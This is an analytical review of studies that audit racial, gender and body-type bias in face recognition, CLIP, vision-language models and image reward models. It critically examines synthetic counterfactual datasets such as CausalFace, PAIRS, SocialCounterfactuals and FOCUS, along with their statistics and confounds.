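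A face recognition system decides whether two pictures show the same person. For synthetic faces there is no true answer, and an edit meant to add a smile may change a face so much that it looks like somebody else. Liang and colleagues therefore used human judgement as the standard. They made 12,000 pairs from versions of the same prototype and 36,000 from different prototypes of the same race and gender. Nine people rated each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different", giving 432,000 ratings. Ratings of single faces brought the total to 555,000.

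The researchers combined nine answers by dropping the two highest and the two lowest and averaging the other five. Suppose "likely same" counts as 0, "likely different" counts as 1, and the answers for a pair are 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The middle five average 0.25, which is below the cut-off of 0.3, so the pair counts as the same person.

The paper calls the annotators consistent because the standard deviation of their answers was typically about 0.3. That is generous, since nine people picking at random from the five options would have a standard deviation of about 0.35. Averaging the nine answers removes much of the noise, but nine new annotators could easily reverse the verdict on a pair near the cut-off. But the overall pattern of results was the same with cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.4.

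The researchers tested three public research models, and all three made the fewest errors on white men and women. When age varied, all three did worst on Black men, and when pose varied, one did much worse on Black women. Changes in pose and expression affected the models more than changes in age and lighting.

As in the grid study, an "error" is a disagreement with the annotators. People tend to recognise faces of their own group more accurately, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their annotators came from different parts of the world. If most annotators were worse at judging Black and East Asian faces, some of the models' extra errors would be the annotators' mistakes. The annotators' answers showed no sign of this, since their distribution was similar for every group.

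The researchers also excluded pairs with faces that looked very fake, which removed fewer than 3% of the pairs. One of the main reasons faces got high fakeness scores was that they showed men with hairstyles more typical of women, so this exclusion has the same drawback as discarding faces of disputed gender, though on a very small scale.

### Scoring a picture against a sentence

In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) used the same 100 seeds to test CLIP, an OpenAI model that compares pictures with text. They studied whether the race and gender of a face change how closely CLIP matches it to descriptions of character. Their version of the set varies the faces in finer steps. For each prototype, it adds nine pictures for age, nine for smiling, seven for lighting and four for pose, which makes 18,000 pictures in all.

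CLIP converts a picture into a list of numbers $\mathbf{i}$ and a sentence into a list $\mathbf{t}$ of the same length. The cosine similarity between them is

$$\cos(\mathbf{i}, \mathbf{t}) = \frac{\mathbf{i} \cdot \mathbf{t}}{\lVert\mathbf{i}\rVert \, \lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert}$$

It equals 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Hausladen and colleagues compared each face with sentences such as "a photo of a friendly person". They took the adjectives from two theories in social psychology and grouped them into eight dimensions, including warmth, competence, and positive and negative agency (for example, "powerful" and "powerless").

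From each score they subtracted the picture's similarity to a neutral sentence without the adjective:

$$\Delta\cos = \cos(\text{picture}, \text{"a photo of a friendly person"}) - \cos(\text{picture}, \text{"a photo of a person"})$$

(They also averaged over four wordings of the sentence.) To see why this matters, suppose each list has only three numbers and length one, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching numbers. Let the neutral sentence be (1, 0, 0) and the "friendly" sentence be (0.8, 0.6, 0).

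| Picture | Its numbers | "Friendly person" | "Person" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| B | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

Picture A has the higher raw score only because it is closer to "person". Adding "friendly" makes the sentence a worse match for A and a better match for B. Similarly, in CausalFace, the neutral sentence matched Asian women best and Black men worst. Without subtracting the neutral score, Asian women would score higher on many adjectives just because they match the neutral sentence better.

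The subtraction suits a study of impressions, but not every audit. An image search that ranks pictures by raw similarity would show A before B to someone looking for a friendly person. An auditor of that search engine needs the raw scores, because the subtraction removes a difference that affects what users see.

### What moved CLIP's scores

To compare attributes, Hausladen and colleagues drew pairs of pictures that differed in only one attribute, such as a frowning and a smiling version of one face, and recorded the absolute difference between their adjusted scores. They drew 1,000 pairs for each of the eight dimensions, which gave 8,000 differences per attribute. Switching to another seed of the same race and gender changed the scores most, more than changing the race or gender of one seed. Smiling changed the scores more than age did.

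Race and gender can still matter when individual faces differ more. Suppose friendliness scores typically differ by ten points between two white women, and the Black version of each face scores two points lower than the white version. The individual difference outweighs the racial one in any single pair of strangers, but over thousands of pictures the individual differences average out and the two points remain. The finding is a reason to distrust small audits, since someone with five unmatched faces per group would mostly be measuring which faces they happened to pick.

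The paper also reports that lighting had as much impact as age, because the gap between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). That does not show the two were equal. To show that, the researchers would have needed to decide in advance how small a gap counts as negligible, and then show that the real gap is smaller. Still, the sample was so large that the result does suggest nearly equal impact within the set. With 8,000 differences for each attribute, p = 0.06 means that a randomly chosen difference for one exceeds a randomly chosen difference for the other only about 51% of the time. But all of these differences come from the same 100 seeds, so the gap might be clear with another 100 seeds.

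A more serious problem is that the comparison depends on how much the researchers changed each attribute. They required the two ages in a pair to be at least 1.1 apart on the set's scale, but set no minimum difference for lighting. The lighting conditions also included light from below, which is unusual in photographs and produced some of the lowest scores. With a larger minimum for age, or milder lighting, age could well have had a larger effect than lighting.

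Lighting and smiling also changed the scores in different ways. Evenly lit faces scored higher on both positive and negative adjectives, with an average correlation of 0.93 between opposite dimensions. For pose, the correlation was 0.79. Smiling instead pushed positive and negative agency in opposite directions (−0.99). For communion, which sets words like "trustworthy" against words like "untrustworthy", the correlation was −0.54, which was not significant with only ten levels of smiling. Most of the lighting effect therefore cancels when an auditor compares "trustworthy" with "untrustworthy", which is presumably why Hausladen and colleagues elsewhere call CLIP "relatively insensitive" to lighting. But an auditor who measures only "trustworthy" could mistake the effect of better lighting for bias in favour of a group.

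They also describe CLIP's judgements as human-like, mainly because smiling made them more positive. But they did not ask people to rate these faces for warmth or competence, and some of the age patterns differed from those in published studies of human viewers. For a newer model, Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds*, reports that ChatGPT's ratings of attractiveness, dominance and trustworthiness generally followed average human ratings. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) cautions that such agreement doesn't show that models perceive faces as people do.

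### Black women at both extremes

Most strikingly, frowning Black women had the lowest scores of the six groups in seven of the eight dimensions. One of those seven covers negative traits such as dishonesty, so a low score isn't always unfavourable. Black women's competence scores also rose most steeply with smiling, from the lowest of any group when they smiled least to the highest when they smiled most.

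This makes it hard to say in general whether CLIP associates Black women with competence less than it does other groups. An auditor using frowning portraits would conclude that it does, while one using broadly smiling portraits would conclude the opposite. Holding expression constant is not enough, because the result depends on which expression the auditor chooses.

Competence scores fell with age for white women and more steeply for Black women, but stayed roughly level for men. Warmth scores were lowest in middle age for Black women and highest in middle age for white women. The images that vary age all show the same expression, so they can't show whether a smile would offset the lower competence scores of older Black women.

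The pictures of Black women might share an unintended feature. Hausladen and colleagues looked for differences in brightness and found a few. Backgrounds were lightest in the Asian versions and darkest in the white ones. Backgrounds were also slightly darker for women, and clothing was slightly darker for men. Liang and colleagues had whited out everything except the head for their test, but the CLIP study only cropped the pictures more tightly, so some background remained.

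These differences are probably too small to explain the result. Brightness differed by at most about 4% between men and women, and the Black versions had neither the lightest nor the darkest backgrounds. Hausladen and colleagues also corrected for a slight link between smiling and brightness, and the scores barely changed. Repeating the analysis on faces with white backgrounds would be an easy check. Earrings or hairstyles that the generator adds more often to Black women would be harder to rule out, because nobody rated those.

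The results also come from one version of CLIP. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* compared 43 CLIP models and found that human-like impressions of traits that can't be seen, such as trustworthiness, appeared only in models trained on the largest dataset. Another CLIP model might therefore not show this pattern for Black women.

### The same analysis on photographs

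Hausladen and colleagues repeated the analysis on 38,744 photographs from FairFace and 14,630 from UTKFace, another collection with race, gender and age labels. In CausalFace, the six groups formed fairly distinct clusters when plotted by positive and negative agency. In the photographs, the clusters overlapped and the age patterns for Black women did not appear. The researchers conclude that uncontrolled differences in smile, lighting and pose obscured them.

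They may be right, although random variation should largely average out in collections of this size, unless some age groups were very small. The mix of expressions is a more plausible reason. CausalFace keeps the expression fixed as age changes, whereas people in photographs often smile, and smiling changed the scores of Black women more than those of others. This could weaken the age pattern in photographs even if CLIP treated real and synthetic faces identically.

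But the pattern might also exist only in synthetic faces. In tests of models that score picture quality, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) found that effects measured on synthetic faces reversed, disappeared or shrank on real ones. Hausladen and colleagues try to rule this out by showing that CausalFace resembles the two photograph collections on six summary measures. One is the average raw similarity to positive adjectives, multiplied here by 100:

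| Faces | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 24.07 | 23.42 | 22.68 |
| White | 23.55 | 23.07 | 22.25 |
| Black | 23.22 | 22.61 | 21.93 |

The order is the same in all three, which counts in the synthetic faces' favour. But for white faces, the gap between CausalFace and FairFace (0.48) is larger than the gap between white and Black faces within CausalFace (0.33). The two photograph collections differ by even more (0.82), so the measure is too coarse to show whether the synthetic faces are abnormal. Similar averages also don't show that adding a smile or twenty years would change a real face's score in the same way as a synthetic face's.

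The table also contradicts the paper's statement that demographic biases are "no longer apparent" in the photographs. On another of the six measures, which ranks pictures by how well they match a description, Black faces filled only about a quarter of their target share of the top 1,000 pictures in FairFace. An auditor using either collection would have found a racial gap in the raw scores but missed the particular pattern for Black women.

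To help explain why the pattern for Black women did not appear in the FairFace photographs, the researchers could have people rate the smiles in a sample of them, then compare women of different ages who smile equally. If the pattern appeared, uncontrolled expressions had probably hidden it. If it did not, the image generator would become the more likely source of the pattern.

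## PAIRS and SocialCounterfactuals: the same scene generated with different people

CausalFace pictures show little besides a head, so researchers can't use them to test how a model describes people at work or on the street. Vision-language models get many questions about such scenes, for example whether a person in a hospital is a doctor or a nurse. Auditing the answers requires whole scenes in which only the person changes. PAIRS generated such scenes a few at a time and checked them by eye, while SocialCounterfactuals generated more than five million pictures and used software to discard most of them.

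### Fifty scenes with two readings

*Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) introduced PAIRS, which is built from 50 scenes that a viewer could interpret in two ways. Each scene comes in four versions, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. Twenty scenes show someone at work in clothes that fit both a male-dominated and a female-dominated occupation, such as scrubs. Another 20 show everyday activities such as cooking or riding a bus. In the last ten, the person could be doing something criminal or innocent. For example, someone opening a window may be a burglar or the owner of the house.

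Fraser and Kiritchenko made the pictures with Midjourney, a commercial image generator, between May and August 2023. They first requested a photo portrait of, for example, a person cooking dinner. Once they had a usable picture, they ran Midjourney's variation command on it with a changed prompt, such as one for a Black woman cooking dinner, until they had all four versions. They then checked by eye that the four matched, accepting small, unavoidable differences in the background that seemed irrelevant to how a person would interpret the scene. The labels give the race and gender the researchers intended each picture to show, and they expect an average viewer to agree.

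### Scoring the answers

For the work scenes, the researchers asked each model questions such as "Is this person a doctor or a nurse?" and told it to choose only one. The male-dominated occupation counted as +1, the female-dominated one as −1, and a refusal or any other answer as 0. The association score for a group is the average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{n_{+} - n_{-}}{N}$$

Suppose a model gives 120 answers about men, of which 72 name the male-dominated occupation, 36 name the other and 12 are refusals. The score for men is (72 − 36) / 120 = 0.30. If the counts for women are 48, 60 and 12, their score is −0.10, and the gap is 0.40.

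Bias shows up as a gap in scores between the groups. An unbiased model scores zero for all four people if it refuses or chooses evenly. If it relies on a cue such as an expensive suit, its score is above or below zero, but still the same for all four.

Counting refusals as zero makes it harder to compare gaps between models. miniGPT-4, one of the four models tested, declined to answer about 40% of the questions about social status, while InstructBLIP almost never declined. If both favoured white people equally whenever they answered, miniGPT-4's gap would still be about 40% smaller than InstructBLIP's.

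| Scenes | Example of the choice | Answers per group, for each model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at work | Doctor or nurse | 120 | Significant gender gap in all four models |
| 20 everyday | Wealthy or poor | 600 | Significant race gap in two models |
| 10 possibly criminal | Home-owner or burglar | 60 | No significant race gap |

All four models tended to label men in scrubs as doctors and women in scrubs as nurses. They also tended to label men with headsets as system administrators and women with headsets as receptionists. The status score, which combines five questions, gave more mixed results. When asked where the person lives, all four models placed white people in the suburbs more often and Black people in the inner city more often. The questions about education and about who is the boss showed small, inconsistent differences.

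### The crime question and the crime stories

The finding of no racial gap on the crime question is based on only ten scenes. The 60 answers per race include three runs of every question, and repeated runs show how consistently a model answers about one picture but add little about how it would answer in a new scene. Suppose a model labels Black people as criminals more often in three scenes, with the same difference each time, and labels both races as criminals equally often in the other seven. A paired t-test across the ten scenes would give a p-value of about 0.08, however large the difference was.

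Fraser and Kiritchenko found clear bias against Black men or Black women in three of the same ten scenes when the models wrote about them freely. They compared the words each model used unusually often for each person. All four models associated the Black man in an orange prison jumpsuit with words such as "prisoner" or "criminal". Three did so for the white man and none for the white woman, so gender mattered at least as much as race here. In the courtroom scene, three of the models sometimes linked a Black man or a Black woman to crime, and no model did this for either white person. One model also described nonexistent guns in pictures of Black people with a baseball bat or a ski mask.

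These comparisons are less rigorous than the scored questions. With ten scenes and a large vocabulary, some differences will arise by chance, and they did not all point in the same direction. For example, miniGPT-4 described only the white man in the ski mask as a criminal. One of the six prompts also asked how Americans perceive "people like the person in this image", which invites stereotypes even from a model that would not otherwise produce them. Still, the free text can reveal things that a choice between "burglar" and "home-owner" can't.

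An unbiased story is also harder to define. Fraser and Kiritchenko found that Black characters' backstories often involved overcoming a difficult childhood. LLaVA, for example, placed the Black male runner in a low-income neighbourhood and the white female runner in a private school (though the two also differ in gender). The researchers doubt that a good model should write stories so neutral that readers couldn't tell which of the four people each story describes.

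The scores are now mainly of historical interest because the four models were research systems from 2023. The researchers didn't have access to GPT-4's image input or Google's Bard. Others have since reused the pictures to study different questions. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) collected 2,000 captions for the 200 pictures to study how mentioning a disability changes a description, but it doesn't update the doctor-or-nurse scores. The closest thing to an update is a larger study that tested newer models on three of the open-ended prompts, but it used pictures from SocialCounterfactuals.

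### Keeping the office while changing the person

Howard, Madasu and colleagues generated that set automatically at Intel Labs and described it in *SocialCounterfactuals* (2024). They started from captions such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor", with 260 occupations and four opening phrases. The captions vary two attributes at a time, drawn from six races, two genders and five physical characteristics (skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed). That gives 12 combinations of race and gender, 10 of physical characteristic and gender, and 30 of physical characteristic and race, so the number of captions is

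$$260 \times 4 \times (12 + 10 + 30) = 54{,}080$$

Changing one word of a caption would normally change the whole picture. Stable Diffusion, the image generator they used, starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps. At every step, a mechanism called cross-attention controls how strongly each region of the picture draws on each word. If $m_{ij}$ is the weight linking region $i$ to word $j$, and $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the list of numbers that represents the word, the region receives

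$$\sum_j m_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

Roughly, the weights determine where things go and the word lists determine what they look like. A method called Prompt-to-Prompt reuses the weights from one caption while generating the picture for another. The region that drew on "male" now draws on "female" to the same extent, and the desk and window stay in about the same place. Howard and colleagues extended the method from pairs of pictures to whole sets.

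The captions can't share weights at every step, because some changes require a different body shape or hairstyle. Sharing them for too many steps leaves the person almost unchanged, while sharing them for too few changes the office as well. The best proportion of shared steps differs from picture to picture, so the researchers drew it at random between 10% and 90%, generated 100 candidates for each caption, and filtered the results.

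The first filter used CLIP to remove pictures that matched their caption poorly or had too little in common with the rest of their set. The second removed sexual and other unsafe content. For the last filter, people labelled whether each picture in a sample of the sets showed the intended attributes, and the researchers tuned a rule based on CLIP's scores to match those labels. The finished collection has 13,824 sets with 170,832 pictures, about 3% of those generated.

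In a sample of 100 race-and-gender sets, the last filter raised the share of pictures that matched their captions from 90.8% to 97.5%. That is a good result for an automatic process, but each set has 12 pictures, so if the remaining errors fell at random, about a quarter of the sets would still contain at least one wrong picture.

The filters are better at checking that the person changed than that everything else stayed the same. None of them directly compares clothing, expression or lighting within a set. The last filter may make the faces more stereotyped, because a woman whom CLIP does not readily match to the word "Latino" counts against her set. The labels may also be reliable partly because the ambiguous faces are missing, as Khan and Fu warned about face collections.

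### A skew that chance can produce

Howard and colleagues used the set to test whether searches for neutral descriptions such as "a construction worker" favoured some groups. For race and gender, they took the 12 best-matching pictures for each occupation and divided each group's share by the desired share, which was one picture in 12 because there were 12 groups. MaxSkew is the natural logarithm of the largest of these ratios. It is zero if every group appears once, and ln 4, or about 1.39, if the most over-represented group is Indian men with four of the 12 pictures.

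CLIP averaged 1.02 on a held-out fifth of the occupations, and another model, FLAVA, averaged 0.98. The paper treats such values as significant bias. But drawing 12 pictures at random from 12 equally common groups also gives an average of about 1.0, because the most frequent group usually appears two or three times. These averages therefore don't show that either model favours particular groups.

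They do suggest that CLIP scores the pictures within a set differently. If the person made no difference and everything else matched, all 12 versions of the best-matching scene would get almost the same score and appear together in the results, giving a MaxSkew near zero. Either the person's race and gender or some other difference between the pictures must be changing the order. A third model, ALIP, averaged 1.40, which is harder to explain by chance.

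CLIP's MaxSkew was much lower on two collections of real photographs, at 0.27 and 0.32. Howard and colleagues conclude that their set reveals more skew than existing ones, but they measured skew on the real photographs for one attribute at a time, which means fewer groups. MaxSkew can't exceed ln 2 (0.69) with two genders but can reach 2.48 with 12 groups, so we can't tell from these figures whether synthetic pictures exaggerate the bias.

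### Fifty-seven million answers

Howard then worked with Fraser and Kiritchenko to test models that answer in text. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, collected more than 57 million answers from five open models and a smaller sample from GPT-4o. They used the Perspective API, an automatic service that rates how toxic a text is from 0 to 1, and computed for each set of pictures

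$$\text{MaxToxicity} = \text{highest toxicity} - \text{lowest toxicity}$$

For race and gender, the five open models had average MaxToxicity values between 0.05 and 0.20, depending on the prompt. These averages are hard to interpret because MaxToxicity is the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a set, which can't be negative, so random noise doesn't cancel out in the average. If 12 scores differed only by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, MaxToxicity would still average about 0.10. With 30 pictures per set, it would average about 0.12, so larger sets look more biased even when nothing else differs.

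Howard and colleagues found that 40 to 50% of the answers in the top tenth of MaxToxicity scores described Black men or women, who make up a sixth of the race-and-gender pictures. Noise alone would not produce such a difference between races. The disparity was larger for body type. Obese people make up a fifth of the pictures that vary physical characteristic and gender, but 60 to 80% of the most toxic answers described them.

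Part of the racial disparity may come from the toxicity scorer, Perspective. Fraser and Kiritchenko found that models often mention race when describing Black people but not when describing white people. If Perspective rates a sentence as more toxic because it contains the word "Black", even a polite description can get a higher score. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective may be biased in this way. They checked its scores against human ratings and found substantial agreement overall, but it could still err more often on texts about one group.

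They also gave the models 4,934 real photographs, and all five open models again produced the most toxic text for Black people, so the result isn't purely a product of the image generator. The same scorer judged both sets of answers, however. In another test, they left out the picture and told the underlying language models who was in it. The models' MaxToxicity scores with and without pictures correlated at 0.50 to 0.77. This is some of the best evidence that the problem goes beyond badly matched images, because details such as earrings and lighting can't explain differences between texts written without a picture.

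When the researchers asked for numerical scores of job performance or desirability as a candidate, race and gender mostly made no meaningful difference, though obese people tended to get lower scores. As with the crime scenes in PAIRS, direct questions revealed less racial bias than open-ended ones. GPT-4o had lower toxicity scores than the open models. But it refused 4 to 6% of requests about obese people, roughly five times the rate for other physical types, a difference that an audit would have missed if it discarded refusals.

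### Scoring the pictures themselves

Abdel Magid and colleagues used both sets, along with CausalFace, to audit reward models. A reward model gives a generated picture a score for quality or for how well it fits its prompt, and developers use the scores to train image generators or choose among their outputs. If race and gender have nothing to do with picture quality, the versions of a scene should score about the same. For every reward model, set and prompt, the researchers fitted

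$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender}) + \epsilon$$

where $s$ is the score and $\beta_3$ captures how far the effect of gender depends on race.

Two reward models trained on human preferences, HPS and ImageReward, ranked pictures of white people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest. They did so even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest", so the ranking doesn't simply reflect a closer match between white people and compliments. With prompts about occupations, pictures of women and men each tended to score higher for occupations in which their gender makes up most of the US workforce. These effects were weaker in SocialCounterfactuals than in CausalFace. The researchers suggest that the face mattered less because uniforms and backgrounds also influenced the score, so an audit that used only cropped faces might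 overstate the effect for full scenes.

Abdel Magid and colleagues write that the images "are not strict counterfactuals", because the versions often differ in earrings, facial hair or minor background details. Unlike the regression in the grid study, theirs has no terms for these features. They argue that perfectly controlled counterfactuals don't exist in the real world either, which is true but doesn't show how much of a gap comes from these differences. The racial ranking was consistent across sets made in different ways, which is some reassurance, because a stray difference in one of Midjourney's backgrounds is unlikely to recur in CausalFace. But comparing the sets would not reveal a tendency that all the generators share.

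The audit also includes an experiment that does not depend on how well the pictures match. The researchers used reward models to improve generated pictures step by step, starting with people of different races and using prompts that didn't mention race. Of the people who did not start out white, a classifier labelled 89% as white after optimization with HPS and 76% after optimization with ImageReward.

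### Attractiveness

Image generators may share a tendency to make some groups more attractive than others. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) gave 27 image generators the same prompts, which specified race, ethnicity or nationality but never mentioned looks. They scored the faces with models trained to predict human ratings of attractiveness. For every generator, faces from "White" prompts scored higher than faces from "Black" prompts on both main measures.

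The scoring models may themselves favour white faces, so the researchers also scored photographs of real people. The white–Black gap in those photographs was 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations on the two measures, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 for the generated faces. A constant preference for white faces would have produced the same gap in both sets, so the generators seem to have widened it. The exact size is less certain, because the automatic scores correlate only moderately with human ratings (0.48 to 0.61).

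This matters for audits because attractiveness affects models' scores. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), 47 people ranked sets of four faces that they were told were all AI-generated, though two in each set were real photographs. Of the two real faces, people tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge image quality. The researchers then edited 40 facial attributes one at a time in 100 photographs. For four of the five reward models trained on human preferences, including versions of HPS and PickScore, attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.68.

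Together, the two findings mean that a reward model could show a racial gap without responding to race at all. Suppose a model adds 0.5 points for every standard deviation of attractiveness, and the white version of each scene is 0.6 standard deviations more attractive than the Black version. The white versions would score 0.3 points higher on average. This probably doesn't fully explain the reward-model audit's results, because ImageReward also ranked white people highest, even though its correlation with attractiveness was only 0.30.

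The figures from Alvero and colleagues also don't carry over directly to PAIRS or SocialCounterfactuals. Alvero and colleagues generated each face separately, while PAIRS used Midjourney's variation command and SocialCounterfactuals used shared attention, both of which keep more of the original picture. Having people rate the attractiveness of the faces in both sets would show how large the problem is there.

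Even with such ratings, it isn't clear that an auditor should adjust for them. Standards of beauty may favour white faces, and if a model treats Black people worse because it has learned those standards, adjusting for attractiveness would remove part of the bias the auditor wants to measure. The grid study's third condition, that a regression should leave out anything the attribute influences, applies here too. The case for adjusting is strongest for the part of the gap that appears in generated faces but not in photographs, because that part comes from the generator. It would be sensible to report the result with and without the adjustment.

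### Synthetic examples in place of real ones

Generated pictures may also affect a model differently from photographs of the same kind of scene. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) studied models that receive a few captioned pictures as examples before captioning a new photograph. They replaced the example photographs with pictures generated from the same captions, but kept the test photographs real. They measured bias as the difference between the rates at which the models got men's and women's gender wrong.

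Bias fell in three of the four models when the examples were synthetic, and two image generators gave similar results. But the changes were small. The largest reduced a gap of 2.53 percentage points by 0.90 points, and most were under 0.3 points, which is roughly three photographs out of the 1,000 or so tested per gender. In one of these settings, using different example photographs had changed the gap by about a percentage point.

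The models also mentioned gender less often after seeing synthetic examples, which lowers the error rate because a caption about "a person" can't get the gender wrong. Xiang and colleagues therefore counted only captions that mentioned gender. This helps, but errors could still fall even if the models were no better at judging gender. If the models left out gender mainly for people whose gender was hard to tell, the remaining captions would be about easier pictures.

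The study suggests that a model's behaviour can depend on whether a picture is real or generated, even when the caption is the same. An auditor who mixes real photographs of one group with generated pictures of another would therefore add a confound. The study doesn't show that an audit with synthetic test pictures will find less bias, because it used the same test pictures throughout.

### When a trivial difference is a fault too

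Fraser and Kiritchenko concede that small remaining differences between their pictures could influence a model, but they argue that if such trivial changes increase the bias in its decisions, that is also a problem. They have a point, because an employer should reject a model for screening candidates if its answers depend on the pattern of the curtains, whether or not they also depend on race.

The reply is weaker as a defence of a claim about race, and how much weaker depends on whether the differences are random. If the curtains vary independently of race, they add noise that largely averages out over enough scenes. If Midjourney drew expensive curtains mainly for white people, a model that responded only to curtains would appear to favour white people in every audit with these pictures. Responding to curtains would still be a fault, but it would harm Black people only if they had cheaper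 curtains in the photographs the model received in use. Training the model on more pictures of Black people might not help.

The reply also applies only to differences that are trivial. A beard or a smarter jacket may reasonably change a guess about someone's age or occupation. A model that responds to one is not necessarily at fault, because the auditor has failed to match the pictures. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, warn that tests which only swap identity can confuse its effect with the effects of related cues like these and with random variation in the answers. They recommend that researchers report how they controlled for both. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem of related cues by editing only the face in a real photograph.

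A simple check would be to generate two white men for each scene, as well as a white man and a Black man. Suppose a model answers differently for the two white men in 15% of scenes, and for the white man and the Black man in 18%. Most of the changes would then come from replacing one person with another, regardless of race. If the figures were 3% and 18%, small random differences between the images could not explain most of the changes, but a consistent difference still could, such as a beard that the generator added only to the Black men.

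## FOCUS: editing only the face in real photographs, and whether that changes race

Editing only the face in a real photograph makes unintended differences, such as a beard or different curtains, less likely. Chen and colleagues call their set of edited photographs FOCUS and their set of questions about them REFLECT. The edits kept the scenes nearly constant, but the results varied a lot with the form of the question. Some philosophers and legal scholars also doubt that a researcher can ever vary race on its own.

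### One instruction, 480 pictures

The 48 photographs show CEOs, doctors, cooks, nurses, teachers and lawyers, eight of each. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image model made the ten versions of each photograph, a man and a woman for every group (white, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern). The written instruction was the same for every version except for the target group. It required the same background, body, clothes, expression, lighting and approximate age, and prohibited exaggerated racial traits. It allowed changes to hairstyle and accessories if the new face would otherwise look wrong.

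All 480 pictures are edited, even the white male version of a photograph of a white man. This avoids comparing untouched photographs of one group with edited pictures of the others.

To check that the edits stayed on the face, the researchers located the face with software and measured how much the pictures differed inside and outside it. The average difference was 0.141 inside and 0.022 outside. This is good evidence that the office and kitchen backgrounds stayed largely the same, but an average over everything outside the face can hide a large change in a small area, such as a new hairline.

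They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, identify the race and gender of the people in some of the pictures. Its answers matched the intended race and gender in 97.9% of cases. The paper doesn't say how many pictures GPT-4o labelled, and one error in 48 would give the same figure. No people labelled the faces, so the figure measures only how often a model's labels agreed with the intended ones. It suggests that vision-language models recognise the groups, which is relevant when auditing such models. But high agreement could also mean that the editor drew faces that fit a stereotype of each group, as Khan and Fu suspected of the face collections they compared.

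### Expressions, bodies and a second editor

The editor was instructed to keep the same expression but sometimes changed it. Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model to label each face as smiling, neutral or serious, and 12.1% of the labels differed from the most common one among versions of the same photograph. When they removed those pictures and repeated the question most likely to depend on a smile (which person the model would rather approach), the ranking of groups barely changed (correlation 0.94). However, three categories can't distinguish a faint smile from a broad one, and the paper doesn't report whether expressions changed more in some groups than in others.

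Editing only the face also puts women's faces on men's bodies and vice versa. The researchers therefore split the pictures by whether the new face matched the gender of the person originally photographed. For salary, the gap in favour of men was 0.112 on the paper's scale when face and body matched and 0.148 when they did not, compared with 0.129 overall. They conclude that mismatched bodies did not cause the gap.

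This seems right, although the matched pictures no longer allow a comparison within one photograph. All the men in them come from photographs of men, and all the women from photographs of women. Suppose a man's face adds $f$ to the guess and a photograph that originally showed a man, with his body and clothes, adds $b$. Then

$$\text{matched gap} = f + b = 0.112 \qquad \text{mismatched gap} = f - b = 0.148$$

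so $f$ is 0.130 and $b$ is −0.018. On this simple model the faces account for the entire gap, and the photographs that originally showed men led to slightly lower guesses than the others. (A penalty for odd-looking combinations would cancel out, provided it was the same for men and women.)

A harder problem is that Google makes both the editor and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models in the audit. If the two were trained on similar data, the editor may give a Latina lawyer the features that Gemini associates with Latina lawyers, and the edited picture may affect Gemini's answers more than a photograph of a real Latina lawyer would. Chen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with 12 of the photographs and an OpenAI editor. This gives a useful comparison for Gemini but creates the same problem for GPT-5, which OpenAI also makes.

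The results are less reassuring than the paper suggests. Gemini's salary gap between men and women went in the same direction with both editors in only three of the six occupations, the number expected by chance. Its racial salary gaps always went in the same direction. With two photographs per occupation, the check is too small to show whether the choice of editor affects the results.

A pilot with androgynous faces used a stricter instruction that prohibited any change to hairstyle, makeup, facial hair or accessories. It had 36 pictures each of men, women and androgynous people. The models' answers about education were nearly the same for androgynous faces as for women. On salary, the difference was statistically significant between men and androgynous faces, but not between men and women. That could mean that hair or makeup contributed to the men's advantage in the main set, or that 36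 pictures per group are too few to detect the difference. Running the stricter instruction on all 48 photographs would help show which explanation is right.

### Three ways to ask about pay

The audit covered GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and DeepSeek-VL2. DeepSeek-VL2 gave nearly the same answer to every multiple-choice question, so most of the results concern the other four.

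In the first task, a model saw two versions of the same photograph and had to choose one in answer to each of three questions: who appears to have the higher income, who appears more educated, and whom the model would feel more comfortable approaching for directions. Each photograph had ten versions, which make 45 pairs, so the 48 photographs provided 2,160 pairs per question. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers kept a pair only if the model chose the same picture both times. They discarded 19.2% of the comparisons.

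Men usually won on income and women on perceived safety. White men did particularly well on income, while Black women lost to almost every other group. The table gives the share of the 45 pairings of groups in which one group won more than 90% of the time.

| Question | Discarded | Gemini | GPT-5 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 13.4% | 79% | 71% | 63% | 59% |
| Education | 9.4% | 74% | 68% | 1% | 16% |
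| Perceived safety | 35.0% | 3% | 7% | 21% | 28% |

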